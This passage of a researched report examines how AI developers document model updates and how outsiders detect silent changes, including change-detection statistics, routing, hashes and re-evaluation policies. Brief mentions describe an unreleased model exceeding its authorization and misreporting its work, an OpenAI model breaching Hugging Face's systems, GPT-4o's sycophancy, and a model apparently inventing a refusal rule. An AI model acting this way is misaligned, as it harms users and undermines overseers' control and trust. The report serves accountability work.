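| MentalHealthBench | not reported | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer on HealthBench, in characters | 1,567 | 3,361 | 2,970 |

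The scores fell on all five tests between October 7 and October 29. The drop of about three points on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new score. If the old score is equally uncertain and the two are independent, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

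The new version's health scores were lower even though OpenAI adjusts for answer length, since a longer answer has more chances to include what the graders are looking for. In its August card, OpenAI explained that it subtracts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000. If it used the same formula in October, the unadjusted score fell 4.5 points, from about 58.5 to 54.0, and the adjustment halved that drop.

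The comparison with August is less certain because OpenAI changes its tests and graders over time. If the scores are taken at face value, the October 29 version did worse than the August model on three of the four health tests and better on the one for professionals. It could therefore make fewer factual errors than the August model and still give less useful health advice, for example by leaving out a warning.

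Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. The rise in Luna's errors also complicates that finding, because OpenAI had made Luna less flattering. Brevity may partly explain the rise, since they also found more errors in shorter answers. OpenAI changed length and tone in the same update, so the published scores don't show how much each change affected accuracy.

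OpenAI published much less about what users gained. The German technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae, pointed out that OpenAI's note contains no sample conversations or comparative results showing less flattery. Readers can see how much accuracy fell on several tests, but not how much flattery the update removed. The change might have been worthwhile overall, particularly for people whom the model had encouraged in false beliefs, but nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to judge.

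### Corrections, clarifications and new tests

OpenAI also edits cards after publishing them. The GPT-6 Astra card, first published on September 3, 2026, has a change log with six entries from its first month. OpenAI made several kinds of changes:

- On September 9, it explained its alignment tests in more detail and added that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers.
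- On September 22, along with the correction to Astra's HealthBench scores, it added Astra's results on newer versions of some alignment tests and an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- On September 29, it added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra.

The HealthBench entry corrects an old measurement, while the results on newer alignment tests are new measurements of Astra, which could differ from the old ones just because the tests are different. The log gives a reason for each edit, which keeps readers from concluding that the model changed only because the scores did. It would be more useful if it also kept the figures and the chart that OpenAI replaced or removed.

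The appendix on dots shows that a model's card can cover a new product as well as new weights. OpenAI built these agents on an existing model, but an agent that runs all the time creates risks that a chatbot doesn't. A dated appendix to the model's card makes information about those risks easy to find.

The word "addendum" is a less reliable guide to whether a model is new. OpenAI used it for the October 29 version of Luna, which kept its name, and for *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Automated tools that track the cards can also record revisions unrelated to any change in the model. In early September, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company documents, recorded a revision of the GPT-5.5 card that changed only the links to other pages.

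### Updates that got only a release note

The June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant is the clearest case of a large change in safety that OpenAI described in a release note at the time. OpenAI later published scores for that version, but only because it needed a baseline for the August models. The same happened with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. In both cases, OpenAI published the scores while it was replacing the version or after it had replaced it.

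OpenAI's *Poznámky k vydaniu* (2026), the Slovak edition of its release notes, has entries from November 10 to 13 about a shopping wallet, email address changes, a service for businesses and the countries where GPT-6 Luna can run. These entries explain what customers can do and who has access, but include no safety results.

In one entry, OpenAI says that it will end ChatGPT's two older voice modes on December 11, 2026, and that practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses the model that replaces them, GPT-Live. The entry does not compare how safely the old and new systems respond. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1, but a user would have to know to look for it there.

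Developers are least likely to publish a system card for changes that leave a model's weights alone. OpenAI does not regularly publish cards for changes to its router or safeguards, and it does not publish each new system prompt for ChatGPT. Its 2025 promise to announce even subtle updates applied to the models themselves.

### Anthropic and Google

Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the main system prompt instructions for Claude's website and mobile apps, along with the dates they changed. Readers can compare two versions to see which sentences Anthropic added or removed. xAI published a similar collection of prompts but later stopped updating it.

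The published prompts show how much the instructions have changed since a model's launch, which Anthropic's system cards do not. But Anthropic doesn't publish new safety results with each new prompt, so readers have to guess whether a change in wording affects safety. The prompts also don't apply to customers who use Claude through the API, and they don't cover changes to the filters around the model.

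Anthropic usually gives a model a new version number when it changes the weights. For Claude Opus 4.1, it published an addendum to the Claude 4 card in August 2025. It has also listed dated corrections in some cards. Readers are less likely to apply a card to the wrong model when each set of weights has its own number than when two versions are both called GPT-5.6 Sol. Version numbers do not reflect changes outside the weights, such as those that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

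Google has instead revised its model cards in place. Its cards for the Gemini 2.5 models included the date of the last update and a notice that Google might revise them, for example to add evaluations when it improved a model. This keeps the latest information in one document, but a new file can replace the old results, and a reader then needs a saved copy of the earlier card to check whether the model got worse. OpenAI's August tables are better for that purpose because they show several versions side by side.

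Tracking changes to a single chatbot requires a version number for the weights, the current prompt, a log of corrections, and scores for the old and new versions on the same tests. None of the three companies regularly publishes all four for every change.

### When a worse score stops a release

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use and again before public release.

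OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna despite their worse scores, but that does not prove the releases were mistakes. Sol made about 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's difficult prompts, and its self-harm score was still better than GPT-5.5 Instant's was at release. A company that runs dozens of tests will also see some scores fall by chance. If any drop could block an update, OpenAI might have had to keep a less accurate model in use because of a small loss elsewhere.

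Still, the decision to launch Sol fits poorly with what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode. In May 2025, it said that problems with a model's behavior should be able to block a launch even when tests on live users looked good. Fifteen months later, it found a significant regression on self-harm and launched the model, citing online experiments that looked good. The promise left room for judgment, and OpenAI may have had strong evidence from those experiments, but it published only its conclusion.

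Publishing a regression puts some pressure on a developer. Journalists could report Luna's higher error rates because OpenAI had disclosed them, and researchers can check whether the rates fall in the next version. But this pressure comes after people have started using the model, and it works only if someone reads the tables. A rule that stops releases has to specify the worst acceptable score in advance.

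OpenAI already sets such limits for dangerous capabilities. The August card gives a threshold of 31 percent on a practical virology test, based on human experts' scores, which helps OpenAI decide how dangerous a model's knowledge of biology is. OpenAI gives no comparable limit for conversations about self-harm. It reports that Sol's unsafe messages rose from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, but not whether 15 or 20 percent would have stopped the launch.

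## Can an outsider tell which version is running, and whether it has changed?

Outsiders who use a model through an API can often detect that it has changed, and the cheapest method costs less than a dollar a year per model. Establishing which version is running is much harder. No developer that researchers have examined gives outsiders a way to prove that they are using the model described in the system card. Chatbots are harder to check than APIs because the developer adds its own prompt, filters and routing, and users control few of the settings.

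### What the documents show

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure what developers disclose about changes after launch. It has 29 questions about version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and outside testing. They applied it to nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also used four separate questions to score seven hosts, which are companies such as Amazon and Together AI that run other developers' models for customers.

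One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence in more than 270 entries. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the developers again, so the study doesn't measure how often two raters would agree. Where every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

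On average, developers earned 44 percent of the available points. OpenAI had the most, with 23 out of 37, and Meta had the fewest, with 8. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that customers can use to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
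| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it tested | 0 |

According to the paper's text, four of nine developers document changes in the behavior of existing versions, but the score printed beside it is three. Either way, most developers announce new models more reliably than they announce changes to models that customers already use.

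An auditor who wants to check GPT-5's published safety scores cannot match the model names in its system card to the snapshots in the API. Even if they guessed the right snapshot, they could not tell which usage policy applied during the tests, because OpenAI's policies cover the whole service rather than a particular version.

The model behind the alias deepseek-chat went through ten releases under that name. DeepSeek recorded them publicly, so customers could have learned from its release notes when to test again, but not from the name alone.

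Anthropic came closest to naming what it had tested. Since Claude 4.6, it has used model names that refer permanently to one snapshot, and according to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, it tested the final snapshot. But some of the card's results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a cautious way to estimate danger, though it means some figures do not describe the released model.

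Anthropic still scored zero on verification, because the model name in an API response is only the company's own statement. The standard is demanding, because even a developer that labeled every version honestly would fail it unless it gave outsiders some form of proof. The zero therefore means outsiders have to trust the labels, not that the labels are wrong. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

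A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached a similar result after reviewing the documents of seven developers and six hosts. It looked for a version name for the tested model, a matching identifier in the API, and an explanation of which changes in behavior would lead to new tests or limit the old safety claims. None of the 13 companies provided all three.

The same audit included four small experiments on live systems. The first examined answers that steer the user away from a risky request without openly refusing it, which a simple count of refusals would miss. The second compared DeepSeek V3 on different endpoints, the addresses customers send requests to. The third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated the same prompts over 30 days with settings fixed to reduce randomness. Behavior varied in all four experiments, but the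 researchers could not determine why, because no public information linked the running system to a tested version.

### One model name, several hosts

Customers can often get the same model from several companies, and the version they get may depend on the company. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon listed it until September 10. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Groq, another host, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

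Hosts can also run the same weights at different numerical precision. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, only Together AI published the precision it used for each model. Safety tests rarely account for such differences. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers usually evaluate a model at full precision and seldom check the compressed version that most people use.

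A system card for a widely available model may therefore describe the version one host serves but not the version another serves. Customers can reduce the uncertainty by using a fixed snapshot through the developer's own API, but they still have to trust the developer about which version is running.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, including math problems, sensitive questions, programming and medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

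Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model's behavior can change without a loss of capability. The study lends this some support, because Chen and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A model that skips the steps may get a math problem wrong even if it could still solve it with a different prompt.

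The distinction matters more for safety than for a company whose software depends on the old prompt, since the company's product gets worse either way. A model that refuses fewer dangerous requests after an update may not have learned anything new, but it has become riskier to offer to the public.

The study is also weak evidence of silent updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that OpenAI had labeled the March and June models as separate versions. The study therefore measured how far two known versions differed, which is a separate problem from detecting an unannounced change under a single name.

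### How to detect a change from the answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one partly at random. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. To detect a change, a tester has to show that the answers differ by more than this ordinary variation:

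1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings.
2. Send each prompt several times and save the answers as a reference.
3. Repeat this later with the same prompts and settings.
4. Measure how much the new answers differ from the old ones, compared with the differences within each group.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used version of this method. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, their preferred test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then combines three averages:

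difference = (average match among old answers) + (average match among new answers) − 2 × (average match between old and new answers)

For example, suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model has not changed, an old answer and a new one should also match at about 12, and the difference is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If an old answer and a new one match at only 9 on average, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

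To find out whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the difference again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and counts how many shuffles produce a difference of at least 6. If only 10 do, chance would produce a difference that large about 1 percent of the time.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each version. At the 5 percent significance level, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4 percent. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text that identifies it as a model's output. The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in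 precision, to 16 bits.

It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore notice an update without knowing what the developer trained the model to do.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves as a reference. Each audit cost less than a dollar. At a stricter significance level of 1 percent, eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the originals' answers. On one test, Perplexity's version of the small Llama 3 was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

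Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

The test is less informative for closed models such as GPT or Claude. Nobody outside the developer has the original weights, so a tester can only compare the API's answers with its earlier ones. That can show whether the model has changed since the first measurement, but not whether it already differed from the one in the system card.

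### Cheaper ways to watch an API

Collecting hundreds of answers once is affordable, but repeating this every hour for many models is expensive. One project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Log-probability tracking uses much less text. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could use, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These reveal changes that may not be apparent in the text. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 80 to 70 percent, the model will still usually answer "yes", but the reported log-probability will show the drop.

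Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this several times and average the reported value for each possible token, since the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process different users' requests together. They then compare the averages from two periods. As in model equality testing, they shuffle the measurements to estimate how often chance would produce the difference.

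They compared this method with two others on five small models and 290 altered copies. The alterations ranged from removing many of the weights to a single step of further training. The accuracy score in the table is the probability that a test gives a higher difference score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
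|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra quiz | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Model equality testing did worse in this comparison than in its developers' experiments, partly because many of the alterations were tiny. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the scores may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. No method was good at detecting LoRA, a common form of further training that takes little compute and changes the weights very slightly.

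The main drawback of log-probability tracking is that it works only if the developer reports the probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, reported them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They set the temperature to zero or as low as possible, so that the model should always choose the most likely token. Then they look for prompts, which they call border inputs, where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. On these prompts, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

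To find border inputs, the researchers send very short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different replies. They then collect 50 replies to each as a reference. For each later check, they send five prompts three times each.

One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that picks between two tied tokens with equal probability has a 25 percent chance (2 × (1/2)³) of giving the same one three times in a row. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1 percent. The tester is much less likely to miss a broken tie, because with 50 reference replies they will almost certainly have seen both tokens.

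In tests on altered models, this method reached an accuracy score of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found at least one border input on between 73 and 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched.

### What monitoring has found

Both methods have detected changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints at 10 companies for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in models with published weights, which users might have expected to stay the same.

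A test at the usual 5 percent level, repeated every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. To reduce these, the researchers counted a change only if the measured difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This strict threshold makes the 37 cases fairly convincing, but smaller changes could have gone unnoticed.

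The researchers asked some of the companies to confirm the earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without confirmation, the researchers could not tell whether a change came from new weights or from new software or hardware. One apparent change, at a host called Chutes, was probably superficial, because the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

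The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. One of them was a dated GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024, which the researchers followed from June to December 2025. This is good evidence that OpenAI's fixed API versions stay largely unchanged, but weak evidence about ChatGPT, where OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o under the same name.

Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Public records confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. It had announced this in its change log, but customers who had not read the log might not have known that they were getting a different model under the old name.

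Customers could use either method to decide when to rerun their own safety tests. Neither can replace those tests, because a change in the probability of the first token after "x" doesn't show whether the model has become more likely to help with a crime or encourage a delusion.

### When a provider hides a substitution

These methods work best when the provider is not trying to defeat them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied providers that secretly replace a model with a cheaper one. Asking the model what it is did not help much, because models usually gave only a family name, such as Gemma, and a system prompt could make them name a different model.

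The researchers also trained classifiers to recognize each model's writing style. These can distinguish different models well, but they did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized copy of the original. Quantization was also hard to detect with benchmarks. A large Llama model scored 78.17 percent on a test of general knowledge at full precision and 77.84 percent after quantization, a difference that a tester who runs the benchmark once might mistake for random variation.

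Checking whether outputs match exactly can wrongly suggest that a host has substituted a different model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with randomness turned off and ran the same models on their own machines. The hosts' answers never exactly matched theirs. Differences in hardware and software can change a model's output even when the weights are the same.

A provider can also send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one, so that the combined answers look much like the advertised model's. When 20 percent of the answers came from a quantized substitute, model equality testing did no better than chance. A provider might also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Testers can make this harder by writing their own prompts and changing them often, although this makes their results somewhat less comparable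 with earlier ones.

Companies that resell access to other developers' models have a reason to substitute cheaper ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of the official models on math and science tests. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

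There is little evidence that the major developers secretly substitute models in their own APIs. But research on dishonest providers is still relevant to them, because ordinary routing produces the same mixture of answers as secret substitution.

### Routing between models

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced on its blog that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different model. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. OpenAI's Nick Turley explained on X that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

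OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice in advance, although many users learned of it only when the answers changed. The switch may well have made those conversations safer, since it sent people in distress to a model OpenAI considered better at responding to them. But when a GPT-4o user wrote about a crisis, the relevant safety score was now that of the model that took over, not GPT-4o's.

A related problem arose in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model for some requests. A weaker model might be less able to help with a dangerous task, but it might also give worse medical advice or be easier to manipulate. A tester who treats all the answers as coming from Fable 5 would be averaging the results of two models and could not tell which one caused a failure.

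Testers need to know which model wrote each answer, and a general announcement does not give them that. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that reported its routing decisions in API responses. Outsiders can sometimes use statistical methods to estimate the mix of models. For example, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sets up a test across 16 models that estimates what share of requests a reseller has sent to a substitute. Even an accurate estimate would not show which model wrote a particular answer. A developer could show this by adding a single field to the response.

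### Finding the cause and judging the harm

A detected change could come from new weights, a new prompt, a different filter or a server fault. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the cause. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A tester who noticed the decline might have suspected that Anthropic had retrained or quantized the model.

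Hidden prompts make the cause especially hard to identify. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same model reached by two routes. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, although the logged system prompt contained no such rule. An outsider can't tell whether the host added a hidden instruction or the model invented the rule to explain its refusal.

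Finding out whether a change is harmful takes a different kind of test. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing AI systems, suggests giving the old and new versions the same requests and recording whether each version answers, declines, passes the request to a person, or authorizes an action. The drift score is the share of requests for which these outcomes differ.

This can reveal changes that an average would hide. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests, and the new version refuses 20 that the old one answered but answers 20 that the old one refused. The overall refusal rate is the same, but the drift score is 4 percent, and the developer has 40 requests to read. The update was an improvement if the 20 newly answered requests are harmless questions that the old version refused by mistake, but not if they include requests for instructions for making a weapon.

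*RADE* acknowledges that the drift score misses changes in the content of an answer. If both versions answer a question about a child's medicine but the new one gives the wrong dose, the score stays at zero. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would have been hard to detect this way because the model was still answering the same kinds of questions. Testers would have had to grade the answers for sycophancy.

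The size of the statistical difference between two versions of a model is not a reliable measure of harm either. When Gao and colleagues compared this difference with the gap between the versions' programming scores, it explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap. Two versions can also fail the same task in different ways, so their scores are equal but their answers are very different.

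Most of the methods here apply to APIs, but the best-known failures appeared in ChatGPT, in Grok's replies on X and in Claude Code. An API monitor would have missed the Claude Code changes. To catch such problems, a tester has to send prompts through the product. Products usually don't expose log probabilities or temperature settings, and memory, search results and the date can all change the answer.

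### Terms that restrict testing

A tester may also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, even though it had the highest percentage score for disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to build or support competing products. The other three of the nine developers are Meta, DeepSeek and AI21.

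The count of six depends on a broad reading of those rules. A university group that measures whether a model has changed is not obviously building a competitor, and Chauvin and colleagues tracked OpenAI and xAI endpoints for months. But a developer could object based on the wording, and that may discourage researchers who depend on access for their other work.

In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so Anthropic might treat an academic auditor differently. Some hosts also have restrictions. Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although researchers tested its endpoints, among others, in both 2024 and 2026.

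Technical limits set by developers can also make testing harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests used for log-probability tracking. These requests still worked through OpenAI's own API, and there is no evidence that OpenAI made the change to stop the tracking.

### What a content hash would prove

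A content hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one number in it produces a different hash. If a developer published the hash of a model's weights in its system card and returned it with every API response, a user could check whether the two matched.

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the scorecard, already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash when testing a model and request that exact version later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies and take Replicate's practice as evidence that the obstacle is not technical.

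Anyone can download a model's published weights and calculate the hash, but only the developer can do this for a closed model. The hash would still be useful, because the developer could not later replace the file and claim that the replacement was the one it had tested. An auditor or regulator with access to the stored weights could check that claim without the developer publishing them.

However, a matching hash in an API response does not prove that the server used the matching file. The company that runs the server also writes the response, so through dishonesty or misconfiguration it could return the correct hash while running something else. Cai and colleagues consider a stronger arrangement that runs the model in a protected area of the processor, which can produce a signed record of the software and data it loaded. Users would then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the company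 running the model.

This protection slows the service slightly. On a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by less than 3 percent and increased the wait for the first token by 16 percent. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because providers would have to install suitable hardware and publish enough about their software for outsiders to interpret the signed record.

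A hash also covers only the files that go into it. If OpenAI had published a hash of GPT-4o's weights, it would have revealed the April 2025 update but not the emergency edit to the system prompt that followed. A hash of the prompt could reveal such an edit while keeping the wording secret. The developer would have to leave parts that change routinely, such as the date or the user's name, out of the hash, or it would differ in almost every conversation.

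It would also have to calculate the hash from the fixed instructions in the assembled prompt, just before the prompt reaches the model. When an update to other software brought back Grok's outdated instructions in July 2025, a hash of xAI's prompt file would probably have stayed the same. A hash of the assembled instructions would have changed as soon as the update went live, although someone would still have had to find out what the restored instructions did.

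## When do company policies and laws require a new evaluation?

Most company policies and laws on advanced AI require a new evaluation only when a change could make a model much better at something catastrophic, such as helping to build a biological weapon. The developer usually decides whether a change is that large. An update that makes a model more flattering, makes it less accurate or causes it to keep bringing up a political topic will rarely qualify. Some rules also require a report that goes only to a regulator, so the public may not hear about a required evaluation.

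A re-evaluation trigger is a stated condition under which a developer must test a changed model again. The trigger can depend on what the model can do, how much computing power was used to train it, how long ago it was last tested, or how people can use it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. In each area, OpenAI describes two levels of ability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development.

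The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with in a Safeguards Report, an internal document on the protections around a model. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release to the public;
- any system that acts on its own and substantially advances what AI can do, including important systems used only inside OpenAI;
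- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The triggers therefore depend on capability and conditions of use, not directly on computing power or elapsed time. The first version of the framework, from 2023, however, required OpenAI to run its tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) more than doubled.

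A model covered by the framework goes through automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper checks such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

The example about incremental updates is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to notice an unexpected gain in capability before the rule requires it to test for one. A footnote makes testing even less likely. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High level ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

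The tests are also a poor way to find changes in personality. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available tools, to estimate the most help a malicious user could get from it. This makes sense for assessing weapons risks, but because the tests are designed to bypass the model's normal behavior, they can't show whether that behavior has become more flattering.

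OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but does not define the term. It is more specific about one change to safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

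The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organized than the old one but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. The triggers for a new evaluation have a similar weakness, because words such as "plausible", "significant" and "major" leave OpenAI a lot of discretion.

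Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic relies more on a schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It describes the models' dangerous abilities, their tendencies, the safeguards around them and the remaining risk. Unlike a system card, it does not come out with each new model.

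Between these reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in important settings, and automated research. If Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

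Because Anthropic's policy compares an updated model with every earlier model, an update can greatly improve a model without triggering a separate analysis. Suppose Anthropic retrained one of its smaller models and made it much better at answering biology questions. If the company's best model still answered them better, Anthropic could leave the smaller model until the next scheduled report.

A time-based trigger works even if nobody notices a change, but it can miss versions that are live only briefly. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, was live for about five days. If a company issues a report every 90 days, and the date each report covers is unrelated to the timing of its updates, a version that is live for five days has about a 6 percent chance of being in use on that date. With a report every 180 days, the chance is about 3 percent.

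Anthropic's commitment on changes outside the weights applies to safeguards described in its Risk Reports. Anthropic will either keep to those descriptions or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. This could cover a weaker filter against questions about weapons, though readers might not learn of the change for months. A new instruction about tone would not be covered, because it is not a safeguard.

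Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The policy requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. It also requires one if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 version, "highly capable" is a very high bar. Anthropic also plans to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, but this will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were right.

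Earlier versions of the policy had more numerical requirements. Anthropic (2026) gives a history of these versions, including an October 2024 review of the company's first year under the policy. The company had completed its most recent evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In response, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. It also had not explicitly designed its tests in one area around a required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, because the available methods couldn't predict capabilities that confidently.

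These were small failures, and Anthropic had reasons to change both rules. But people could tell that the company missed the old deadline by three days, whereas nobody can measure how late a company is in judging that a model has become significantly more capable.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

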